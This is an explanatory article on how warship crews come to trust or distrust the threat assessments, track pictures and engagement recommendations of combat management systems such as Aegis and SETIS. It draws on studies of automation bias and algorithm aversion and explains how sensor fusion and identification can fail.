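# Operator trust in threat assessments and engagement recommendations from shipboard combat management systems

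## What a combat management system tells its operators, and what trusting it means

A combat management system is the software that a warship's crew uses to see what is around the ship, judge what is dangerous and direct the weapons. It combines reports from the ship's own sensors with those sent over data links by other ships and aircraft, and shows the result as a single picture on the operators' screens. It also ranks the aircraft, ships and missiles by the danger they pose, and it can propose which weapon to use against which of them, and when. Aegis, the American system that Lockheed Martin builds, is the best known. The French shipbuilder Naval Group makes another, SETIS.

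The crew remains responsible for what the ship does with this output, and often has only minutes or seconds to judge it. Chalmers (1998), in *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, a study for Canada's frigates, noted that a crew may take a missile hit if it waits to resolve its doubts, but may do something terrible if it reacts fast to an apparent threat, as when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Operators in that position cannot recheck everything the software produces, so they have to trust some of it. The practical problem is deciding which parts to trust, and under what conditions.

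### The operations room and the authority to fire

The crew fights the ship from the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center (CIC). On the Canadian frigates that Chalmers studied, the operators sat at consoles and talked over headsets. They worked in sub-teams, roughly one for each kind of warfare, each with a supervisor. Status boards showed the current threats and helped the team start its pre-planned responses, which are drills for events that leave no time for discussion, such as an anti-ship missile appearing on a sensor.

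The captain is responsible for everything the ship does but normally delegates the running of the fight. On a Canadian frigate, the captain usually delegates it to the Operations Room Officer. On a Royal Navy Type 45 destroyer, according to Forces News' *Guns N' Missiles*, the Principal Warfare Officer makes the key decisions and takes the ship into action. US Navy ships have a tactical action officer (TAO). According to the US Navy training text *Division Officer Training*, the captain designates every qualified TAO in writing and usually also grants weapons release authority, so the TAO can order weapons fired when the captain is absent.

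In *This is the TAO*, Runge (2015) interviewed Lieutenant Commander Jeremy Ewing, a tactical action officer (TAO) on the USS Kearsarge. About 25 other sailors are on watch with the TAO at any time, and Ewing advised being comfortable delegating to them. However, the TAO remains responsible for firing weapons and for deciding that someone has hostile intent.

Even so, permission passes through several people. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a console operator who asked the ship's weapons coordinator for permission to "arm and tune" missiles. The coordinator got the TAO's agreement and passed the permission back to the console. Further along the chain, two operators were tracking the targets for the missile mount. They did not know which ships they were tracking, only that a lieutenant and the console operator had told them to do it. So operators trust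 each other as well as their screens, and if the people at the top of this chain miss a wrong identification, there may be no further check before launch.

### One unknown aircraft, from detection to engagement

In a hypothetical case, a frigate's radar picks up an aircraft 70 nautical miles away, flying towards the ship at 420 knots. At seven miles a minute, the aircraft will be overhead in ten minutes and could release a weapon sooner. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, divides the work on such a contact into correlation, classification, identification, threat assessment (also called threat evaluation) and engagement.

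Correlation combines sensor readings over time into one track, the system's record of the position, movement and attributes of a single aircraft, ship or missile. For this aircraft, the readings might be a string of radar echoes, the emissions of its own radar, and a report from another ship over a data link. The system displays the track as one symbol with a course, speed and height, and the operator has to decide whether that symbol really stands for one aircraft. Chalmers points out that reports from other units tend to arrive later than the ship's own, which makes the two hard to match. At seven miles a minute, a report that is 30 seconds old puts the aircraft three and a half miles from where it is now, and the software may then show one aircraft as two, or two as one. Canadian operators did this matching by hand when Chalmers wrote. Babick writes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand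 from Onboard AI in 2027* that the combat systems on a present-day destroyer fuse several sensors at once, each with its own refresh rate and ways of failing.

Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, such as an airliner, a fighter or a patrol aircraft. The system suggests a type as specific as the data allow, and the operator can accept it or keep a less specific description until more data arrive.

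Identification determines whose side a contact is on. Chalmers lists the labels a contact may pass through as evidence comes in: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. The evidence includes the aircraft's height, speed and manoeuvres, whether it keeps to an air lane and whether it flies in a military formation. It also includes the response to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio challenge that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers. A missing reply is weak evidence because the transponder may be broken or switched off.

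The system uses all this to suggest a label. The operator decides whether to adopt it or to spend some of the ten minutes finding out more, for instance by sending a helicopter to look, asking another unit, or turning the ship and watching how the contact responds. The label may need to change later if the aircraft leaves its air lane or starts to descend. This is why de Greef and Arciszewski count continuous monitoring of every track among the team's duties.

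Threat evaluation estimates how dangerous each track is to the ship or to others it protects, and the system ranks the tracks accordingly. This ranking is separate from identity, since a hostile aircraft flying away may pose no direct threat. It matters most when the same weapon is needed against two threats. The operator decides whether the order makes sense given how the contacts relate to one another, which a track-by-track score can miss. In an example from Chalmers, operators detect an aircraft communicating with a surface ship. The aircraft may be passing targeting information, in which case the surface ship needs at least as much attention as the aircraft.

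In the engagement step, the system matches a weapon to the track, calculates when that weapon can reach it, and displays an engagement proposal. The officer with release authority decides whether to fire, and may have good reasons not to, even against a real threat. The attacker may stay outside the range of the ship's weapons, the rules of engagement (a navy's orders on when its ships may use force) may forbid the shot, a friendly aircraft may be in the line of fire, or the crew may want to keep the ship hidden. Ewing's own test was the "deadly force triangle" of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors give fairly direct evidence of capability and opportunity, but intent always has to be inferred. In the exercise Ewing remembered as the hardest watch, 10 to 15 aircraft flew at the ship and tried to provoke its crew into firing unnecessarily.

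At higher levels of automation, the system acts unless somebody stops it, so the human decisions described above are reduced to a chance to intervene. In every arrangement, each step inherits the errors of the steps before it. If each of the four steps before engagement were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. An engagement proposal based on a wrong identity can look as sound as one based on the correct identity.

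### Written rules and learned models

The software behind these steps comes in two kinds, and operators have different grounds for trusting each.

Some of it consists of fixed rules that people wrote. De Greef and Arciszewski describe one in which the system steps in to get a track identified if the crew has not done so by the time it comes within a set distance, the "identification safety range". With the range set at 35 miles, the rule would apply to the invented aircraft five minutes after detection. An officer can look up the distance, predict what the system will do, and object beforehand if the setting is wrong for a crowded strait. Rules like this fail mainly in situations that their writers did not foresee.

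Other software consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes one that the US Navy is buying to spot vessels with cameras and infrared sensors. An earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of data aboard ships for training such models. No engineer wrote a rule for what a fishing boat looks like in infrared at dusk, so officers have no rule to read and object to. The crew has to judge the model by its record, and a record from one sea, season and kind of traffic is weaker evidence about another. The supplier can also send new versions to ships under way, which is useful, but a crew's experience with the old version then applies only partly to the new one.

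When a contract announcement for a current programme uses the word "AI", readers cannot tell from that word alone which steps of the chain a learned model performs.

### What navies have in late 2026, and what they are buying

Aegis has seen heavy use in service. Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had developed and fielded software updates for the destroyers shooting down Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. SETIS is the combat management system of Greece's French-designed FDI frigates. According to the headline of *Combat Management System SETIS* (Σαρικάς, 2026), it uses AI to turn information into power, but this claim is too general to show that a learned model ranks the threats or proposes the engagements.

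Canada is buying Aegis for its River-class destroyers. It originally planned to divide the work between Aegis and a Canadian system, CMS 330. *Canada pivots River-class Destroyer combat system to Aegis and MOTS solutions* (Scott, 2026) reports that the project switched to a full Aegis system to reduce cost and schedule risk, and that the defence department also wanted to preserve Aegis's "proven pedigree". Canada has ordered three ships and expects the first in the early 2030s.

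Naval Today reported in October 2026 that the vessel-detection model is also on order, under a production contract for five US destroyers. It will show crew on the bridge and in the CIC the detected vessels, their types and their predicted movements. The learned model will therefore work near the start of the chain, in detection, tracking and classification. The announcement does not cover ranking threats or recommending fire.

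Beyond these, the Royal Navy has trialled two AI aids, Startle and Sycoiea, and other tools are planned. Naval Group, the vendor of SETIS, is promoting a new generation of the system with what *Inside Naval Group's Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (Naval News, 2026) calls "AI-driven tactical decision support". The US Navy wants a single Integrated Combat System for all its ships, with decision aids to help groups of ships agree on a course of action. In *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023), the Navy's director of surface warfare called it a concept that should become a formal programme within two or three years. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon asked companies in September 2026 for AI that would fuse sensor data on these threats, but the request covers missile defence in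 general and is not specific to ships.

Navies publish little about what runs inside their combat systems, so any survey like this is incomplete. Still, none of these announcements shows a learned model ranking threats or proposing engagements in routine service aboard a warship. So far, operators have mostly had to trust sensor fusion and fixed rules.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

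Trust is an operator's attitude that the system will help in a situation of uncertainty and risk, while reliance is what the operator does with the output. The two often go together, but not always. An operator who doubts the threat ranking may follow it anyway because there is no time to build another. An operator who trusts the ranking may still check every track because the captain's orders require it.

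An operator's reliance on the system is easiest to see when the two disagree. De Greef and Arciszewski propose a design that makes these disagreements explicit. The operator and the system each maintain their own version of the picture, and the software stores the two separately, compares them and alerts the operator to differences. If the operator has labelled the invented aircraft neutral and the system has labelled it suspect, somebody has to decide which label stands.

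An operator's trust is appropriate when it rises and falls with the system's reliability under current conditions. Operators can trust the system too much or too little.

Automation bias means following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system gave no alert. Suppose the system labels the hypothetical aircraft suspect and places it at the top of the threat list. Once the label appears, the operator stops looking for evidence against it and passes the recommendation up to the TAO without checking the console's height readout, which shows the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air lane.

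Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. Suppose the system has raised three false alarms in one morning over clutter near the coast. It then raises a fourth alert for a small, fast contact low over the water, which is in fact a missile. The operator dismisses the alert as more clutter, although alerts of this type are right far more often than the operator's own reading of the raw radar.

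The outcome alone does not prove either error, because an operator can follow generally reliable advice that is wrong in that case, or reject generally unreliable advice that is right. Whether the operator made an error depends on how reliable the advice generally is in those conditions and on what else the operator could have seen in the time available.

### Why maximum trust is the wrong goal

A general increase in trust will not teach operators to doubt the system in the places where it is wrong. A supplier, or a navy that has paid for the system, might still naturally treat low trust as the problem and more trust as the cure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system identifies 95 of 100 tracks correctly and an operator working alone would get 90. An operator who accepts every label ends up with five errors, and one who ignores the system ends up with ten. A third operator overrides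 six labels, four of which were wrong, and corrects those four. That removes four errors and adds two, which leaves three. If all six overridden labels had been right, the total would have been eleven.

If the operator trusts the system completely, all five errors stand and the operator only adds delay. Some errors are also worse than others, since one of the five might be an airliner labeled hostile. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that when the cruiser Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in December 2024, US Navy investigators counted the crew's over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology among the failures, but put most of the blame on the captain, who decided to engage.

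Babick, writing from the point of view of a destroyer's executive officer (the second in command), wants sailors to trust AI "enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". This target is right but incomplete, because how much a crew should trust the system depends on where the ship is. Chalmers notes that close to shore, clutter from the land degrades the sensors, attacks leave less time to react, and fishing boats, freighters and airliners crowd the picture. An enemy may also be jamming or feeding false signals. A crew that learned to accept its identifications in the open ocean has good evidence of how the system performs there, but should expect more errors from the same software near the coast.

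## How operators come to trust or distrust the machine

Sailors usually have an opinion of a combat management system before they first use it, because instructors have described it and shipmates have praised it or complained about it. If the system is as well known as Aegis, they probably start out inclined to believe what it shows. Their opinion then changes with time at the console, where one false alarm in the middle of the night may affect it more than a month of correct tracks. How much operators rely on the system at any moment also depends on factors unrelated to its quality, such as how busy they are and how good they think they are at the job.

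### Performance, process and purpose

Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) credits *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) with the first model of how trust should relate to what the automation can do. Lee and See drew on studies of trust between people and in machines, and sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose.

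Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past. An operator who has watched it hold a track on a low-flying helicopter through a week of bad weather has performance-based grounds for trusting it.

Process refers to how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An officer who knows that the software weighs height, speed, air lanes and IFF replies has reason to trust its assessment of an ordinary airliner, but to doubt it when the airliner's transponder is broken.

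Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether the crew is using it for that. A belief about purpose is a belief about the people who specified and built the system, since software has no intentions. If they designed a threat ranking for missile attacks in the open ocean, a crew has less reason to trust it to sort speedboats in a strait.

People who lack one of these grounds for trust guess at it from the others. An operator who has seen a month of correct identifications may suppose that the software analyzes the radar returns closely, when it relies heavily on IFF replies. The guess does no harm until the ship meets aircraft that do not reply. This is one reason why, as Lee and See report, trust that rests on a single ground tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. An operator who trusts the system only because of its good results has no other reason to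 trust it when the results turn bad. One who also understands the process can often tell that the failure is limited to one condition and keep using the system in others.

Operators can have faith in automation before they have seen it do much. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. A sailor who has just finished a course on a new system is in about the same position.

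Trust can also fit a system well on average but badly for particular functions or at particular moments. Lee and See call how closely trust follows these differences "specificity". It is low in an operator who simply trusts Aegis as a whole. An operator who trusts its air tracks, doubts its small surface tracks in heavy rain, and doubts them less when the rain stops has high specificity, and is much better placed to catch the errors that matter. Operators don't calculate all this during a watch. Lee and See think people also judge by category ("this is like the system on my last ship") and by feeling, and that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

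### Reputation, shipmates and command

A warning system's reputation can change how quickly people respond to it. In an experiment from the 1990s that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. On a ship, gossip could speed up or slow down responses in the same way, and a chief's joke about a console could do as much damage as a real fault.

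For *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from people in naval intelligence about gaining or losing trust in an AI tool. Endorsement by colleagues came up in half of the stories about gaining trust and in none of those about losing it. One analyst had some trust in a tool before using it because "I trusted the team I was joining". That is a reasonable way to start, since the team had experience the newcomer lacked. But if ten team members all got their opinion from the same petty officer, their agreement is about as much evidence as one opinion.

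Command can order operators to rely on the machine whether or not they trust it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that if standard procedures direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from operator bias. A captain who praises quick acceptance and questions every override encourages similar overtrust without a written procedure. Field (2020), in *The facilitation of trust in automation*, a doctoral thesis on military culture, notes that few studies have examined how organisational culture affects trust.

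Some people are more trusting than others, but the evidence for picking sceptics to work in the operations room is poor. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for people who scored low. One possible explanation, which they say needs more study, is that trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what they see.

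### False alarms, missed threats and single errors

False alarms and missed threats affect operators' trust in different ways. After a string of false alarms, operators have reason to doubt the next alert, so they respond more slowly or not at all, and risk dismissing a real missile as clutter. After a miss, they have reason to doubt a screen that shows no threats. They may react to alerts as fast as ever, but they also go back to the raw radar, ask the lookouts, and search for contacts the system should have found, which can take attention away from everything else. The two effects can overlap, since an operator who is fed up with false alarms may well stop trusting an empty screen too.

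Crews are also far more likely to find out about a false alarm than a miss. A false alarm usually becomes obvious to everyone within minutes, but a miss comes to light only if another sensor, another ship or the threat itself exposes it. In peacetime, an undetected fishing boat just passes astern. Most of the errors a peacetime crew notices will therefore be false alarms, even before allowing for how rare real attacks are, and the crew is likely to become more inclined to dismiss alerts. In Dorton and Harper's stories, errors and false alarms figured in three of the five losses of trust, but nobody mentioned their absence as a reason for gaining trust.

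That last finding suggests why one conspicuous error can outweigh many successes. Suppose an operator has watched 200 identifications and 199 were right. If the next one is wrong, the record falls from 99.5% to about 99%, but the operator's trust often falls by more than this small change warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally highly reliable. Operators expect correct output, so they barely notice it, and in routine traffic they often never learn whether a label was right. An error is unexpected, and if it nearly caused a launch, it is also frightening.

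A single error can sometimes justify a large drop in trust. Dorton and Harper describe a case on an aircraft carrier off Virginia, where a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft to the TAO, who nearly sent the ship to general quarters (battle stations) before realising that the aircraft could not possibly be there. The sailor did not know that the software labelled every track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. It would have made the same error on any track with the same ambiguity. The one failure was therefore stronger evidence about labels of that kind than hundreds of correct labels on easy tracks, though it had little bearing on whether the system measured course and speed correctly.

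The TAO's distrust was directed mostly at people: the junior sailor, the supervisor and the whole section. The sailor became afraid to make decisive calls, and the section spent nearly half the deployment making correct calls and answering requests for information before the TAO trusted it again. Trust in the software may be harder to repair, since software cannot apologise or show that it has learned. In another of the stories, knowing the cause of the errors helped. A signals intelligence collector found that a tool was poor at classifying signals but good at flagging ones that a person might have missed, and so kept using it only for flagging.

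The same approach would suit an operations room after a bad call. The crew needs to know which function failed and in what conditions, and then to see that function work in those conditions. A hundred good tracks in clear weather are weak evidence that the supplier has fixed a fault that appears in rain.

### Why a system that is nearly always right gets less checking

Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The comparison does not separate high accuracy from steady accuracy, so it does not show that every gain in accuracy makes people more careless. Still, the finding is what one would expect of console operators.

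An operator who handles 20 tracks in a watch and checks every label will find an error every two or three watches if one label in 50 is wrong, but only once in 50 watches if one in 1,000 is wrong. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, and the operator always has other work to do.

Checking a more reliable system less may be reasonable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the worse system makes 20 errors in 1,000 labels and the operator catches half of them, so ten get through. The better system makes one error, which gets through because the operator has stopped checking, but the ship is still better off. If an enemy then starts jamming or the ship moves inshore, and the better system also starts making 20 errors, all 20 get through. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated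 navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

### The nine-country study and the West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested how ordinary people respond to military advice from an algorithm. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft and some of its features were hidden.

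In each test round, participants first made their own identification. In some rounds they got no advice and that answer stood. In the others, they got advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

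The chance that people would change an answer on an algorithm's advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people think they understand AI before they know its limits. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for people with the most background is probably based on few people.

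Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. Describing how the adviser had been tested substantially influenced people who already had above-average trust in AI, but influenced others less. A test report may therefore be least persuasive to operators who are skeptical of AI.

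In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or under and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 rounds) |
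| Counted as rejecting the algorithm's right advice | 44.4% (229 of 516 rounds) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592 rounds) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice when it came | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (95% interval 15.0 to 21.3) |

The two rows with counts use the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice. The predictions in the last row cover only the rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice accuracy, attitudes to AI and background in AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

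Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them. The matched public sample barely responded to either factor. Overall, cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. Both rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% and 23%, but their ratio is similar.

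The cadets' true rate of algorithm aversion, meaning how often they rejected right advice, could be much lower than 44%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did nothing for algorithm aversion. But their table seems to count every easier round in which an algorithm gave advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and an algorithm advised in four of the nine possible conditions, which should produce about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the table. About half of the advice was right, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice. That is hard to believe of people who scored 77% in practice, unless many of the "rejections" came from cadets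 who already had the right answer and kept it.

This problem doesn't undermine the result for wrong advice, which may even be stronger than it looks. Wrong advice can only spoil an answer that was initially right, and the cadets probably started with more right answers because they were better at the task.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets probably did better because of their military education and exposure to AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, 45% of those invited. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the adjusted comparison, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is weak evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

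These findings are weak evidence of how operators behave on a ship under attack. The cadets were training to be army officers, and most had probably never seen an operations room. They judged still pictures of aircraft, alone and with nothing at stake. They had to answer "friendly" or "enemy", whereas a naval operator can label a track unknown and send a helicopter to look. They had no TAO waiting for an answer and no experience with the adviser, only a sentence about its testing. The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers and far worse than any navy would accept at sea, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat when the system gives no alert. It does offer some evidence that young people heading for military careers are not unusually prone to obey a machine.

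### Workload and fatigue

Operators can distrust a system and use it anyway. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) tested this with 40 of the institute's students and officer cadets. They played weapons directors, who sit in a radar aircraft and send fighters against incoming threats. The software recommended which aircraft to send where. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click, accept all the current ones from a menu, or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

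Daly told half of the participants that an enemy cyberattack had recently brought down the system and that its recommendations were now in question. Half of those warned and half of the rest also had about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with, which made four groups of ten. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the automation from 1 to 6.

| What participants heard | Task load | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
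| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problem mentioned | Low | 4.7 | 82% |
| No problem mentioned | High | 4.9 | 84% |
| System suspect | Low | 3.5 | 42% |
| System suspect | High | 3.4 | 62% |

The warning reduced trust by about the same amount whether people were busy or not. When they were not busy, they acted on their distrust and accepted well under half of the recommendations. Their acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher when they were busy, although they trusted the system just as little.

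With ten people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain, and the participants were not trained weapons directors. Accepting a recommendation was also much quicker than working by hand, so some of the busy participants may have reasonably preferred a doubtful recommendation now to a good decision too late. Daly counted how many recommendations people accepted, not how many of the accepted ones were bad. Still, the result casts doubt on any plan that relies on a warning to make a crew careful. If a TAO announces during a raid that the track picture is unreliable, the operators may believe it and still go on accepting tracks because they have no time to do anything else. The warning would work better if the operators' load were also reduced, for instance by handing some of the tracks to another console or ship.

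Lee and See describe research in which drivers who trusted neither automated hazard signs nor themselves had a higher workload. A newly qualified operator on an unfamiliar system could easily be in the same position.

Fatigue probably acts much as workload does, because checking takes effort and a tired operator has less energy for it. A tired operator is also more likely to miss the signs that something needs checking. Daly's two-hour sessions and the West Point survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, were too short to measure how operators behave in the sixth hour of a night watch. That gap matters for ships that stay at high readiness for weeks.

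### What naval personnel say

Understanding was the most common factor in Dorton and Harper's nine stories, appearing in eight of them, including all five about losing trust. In one, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool's recommendations, because nobody knew how the tool had produced them. Usefulness came second, appearing in six. Predictability did not come up at all, and one participant, who worked in submarine warfare, explained that ambiguous information was the nature of the work. Nine stories is a small number, and asking people for a defining event will bring out dramatic ones and leave out trust that built up slowly. Still, the stories suggest that these users could forgive a wrong answer if they knew why it was wrong.

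McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, got similar answers when they asked 12 people with military command-and-control experience, not necessarily all naval, what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The most common reason for trust was understanding its decision logic. Respondents also wanted a good track record, a signal when a problem was beyond the machine's abilities, and a way to see the raw sensor data. They would lose trust if the machine acted erratically or surprisingly, gave bad information, or acted without a human. All 12 worked for Sonalysts, which also employs Dorton and Harper, and none had used a machine mature enough to be called a teammate, so they were mostly predicting their own reactions.

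Such predictions can be wrong. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then rejected the automated aids more often.

In *On the Bridges*, Barrett-Pink, Alison and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire to ask 46 serving Royal Navy personnel at the Maritime Warfare School about equipment they actually had. The respondents accepted that the navy needs automation to keep up with more complex threats, but complained that new systems often arrive unfit for purpose. They blamed this on the way the navy consults its personnel and buys its equipment. The unfit systems created extra work and were used less appropriately. Distrust of this kind is partly a correct judgement about the product, so a training course on trusting automation would be the wrong remedy.

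Civilian mariners offer a rough comparison with naval operators. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed 66 seafarers and nautical students an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Most neither distrusted it nor strongly endorsed it, and they generally said it had not changed what they meant to do. The attitudes of older and more experienced participants did not differ significantly from those of the rest. In written comments, some participants worried about faulty sensors, jamming and false GPS signals, and several expected that junior officers who had the assistant from the start would never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

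## Checking the fused picture

Checking a combat management system's output starts with its tracks, because threat rankings and engagement proposals both depend on them. A track built from a minute of fresh radar detections can look much like one built from a single late report from another ship. Operators can tell them apart only if they know roughly how the software produced each symbol.

### From radar contacts to a track

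Each radar sweep produces a set of contacts, which are points with a range, a bearing and sometimes a height or closing speed. Some come from aircraft and others from waves, rain or birds. The software has to determine which contacts belong to the tracks it already holds, a step engineers call association.

Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, describe how this works on US aircraft carriers. For each track, the software predicts where the object should be at the next sweep and sets a window around that point. If a contact falls inside the window, the software treats it as the same object. The less certain the prediction or the sensor, the wider the window has to be. If it is too narrow, an aircraft that turns escapes from its own track. If it is too wide, the track picks up contacts from something else. The chance of that kind of mistake is

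P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

where A is the size of the window, G is the size of the surrounding region and N is the number of contacts in that region per sweep. Suppose the window covers a thousandth of the region. With 50 stray contacts, the chance that at least one lands in the window by accident is about 5%. With 300, as might happen close to a coast, it is about 26%. The risk also grows when the radar misses an aircraft for a few sweeps, because the prediction becomes less certain and the window widens.

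After the software accepts a contact, a filter updates the track. It combines the predicted position with the measured one, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If they are equally uncertain, the new position is halfway between them. Thomas and colleagues note that the carriers' system uses a filter that is deliberately slow to respond for scheduling weapons, so that the assignments don't keep changing, and a more responsive one for pointing the radar that guides the missile. The engagement schedule may therefore take a little while to reflect an aircraft's sharp turn.

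Contacts that fit no existing track may start a new one. A common rule requires four contacts in the right windows within seven sweeps. A looser rule gives earlier warning but more false tracks. The carriers' system can start a track from two contacts if their measured closing speeds match, or even from one if it is fast, close and inbound. A real missile leaves no time for more, so the most alarming tracks can have the shortest histories. The software keeps a separate quality score for each track and can display the track before the score is high enough to allow automatic engagement.

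Other ships and aircraft add their own information. The carriers' system belongs to the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) network, which shares radar measurements between units so that each can build the same composite tracks. Link 16, the standard data link of US and allied forces, mostly carries finished tracks. The software then has to match whole tracks to each other before merging them, without the original measurements, as Thomas and Turpen (2013) point out in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*.

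### How a track gets its identity

The strongest evidence that an aircraft is friendly usually comes from the aircraft itself, which can report its position and identity over Link 16 and answer an IFF query. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes Mode 5, the current military form of IFF. The ship sends an encrypted query, and the aircraft's transponder sends an encrypted reply after a short random delay, so that replies from closely spaced aircraft don't overlap. Just before firing, the ship can send a last query that the transponder answers even in standby.

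The software still has to attach the reply to the right track. If another ship interrogated the aircraft, the reply also has to cross a data link. In a joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, Aegis could not use its Mode 5 equipment at first because the published start-up instructions were wrong. Some other systems could not pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. The Navy has since corrected the instructions, but the test shows that an aircraft can reply correctly and still appear on an operator's screen without a friendly label.

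### What each failure looks like

The Pentagon's SIAP System Engineering Task Force, set up to define a good air picture, lists eight qualities in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003). Roughly, every object should have exactly one track, which should stay with the object and give its position accurately. The object's identity should be present, correct and unambiguous, and every unit should hold the same picture. The task force did not list timeliness separately because late data degrades the other qualities. Operators should still check it separately, since the age of a report can be the first sign that its position is wrong.

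Late reports or a slight mismatch between two ships' position data can give one aircraft a duplicate track. The display then shows two symbols close together on nearly parallel courses. If only one is labeled friendly, the other looks like an unidentified aircraft following a friendly one. In the opposite error, two aircraft in close formation appear as one symbol.

Units may also show the same aircraft differently without their crews knowing. *Navy Interoperability*, by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter each show an approaching jet with a different position, course or identity. CNA considers this situation very common. Its analysts find such errors after exercises by comparing each unit's recordings with GPS data from the aircraft. During a fight, crews would have to compare tracks by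 voice.

Swapped tracks are harder to notice. When two aircraft cross, each may fall inside the other's window, and the software may continue each track with the wrong aircraft. The operator still sees two symbols with two sensible labels, but the label assigned to an airliner may now be on a fighter. A sudden change of speed or height at the crossing is the best clue.

Stale data can look current. Many systems keep moving a symbol along its last known course for a while after detections stop, so it may still be moving smoothly across the screen after the real aircraft has turned away. A symbol may also jump each time a late report arrives from another ship.

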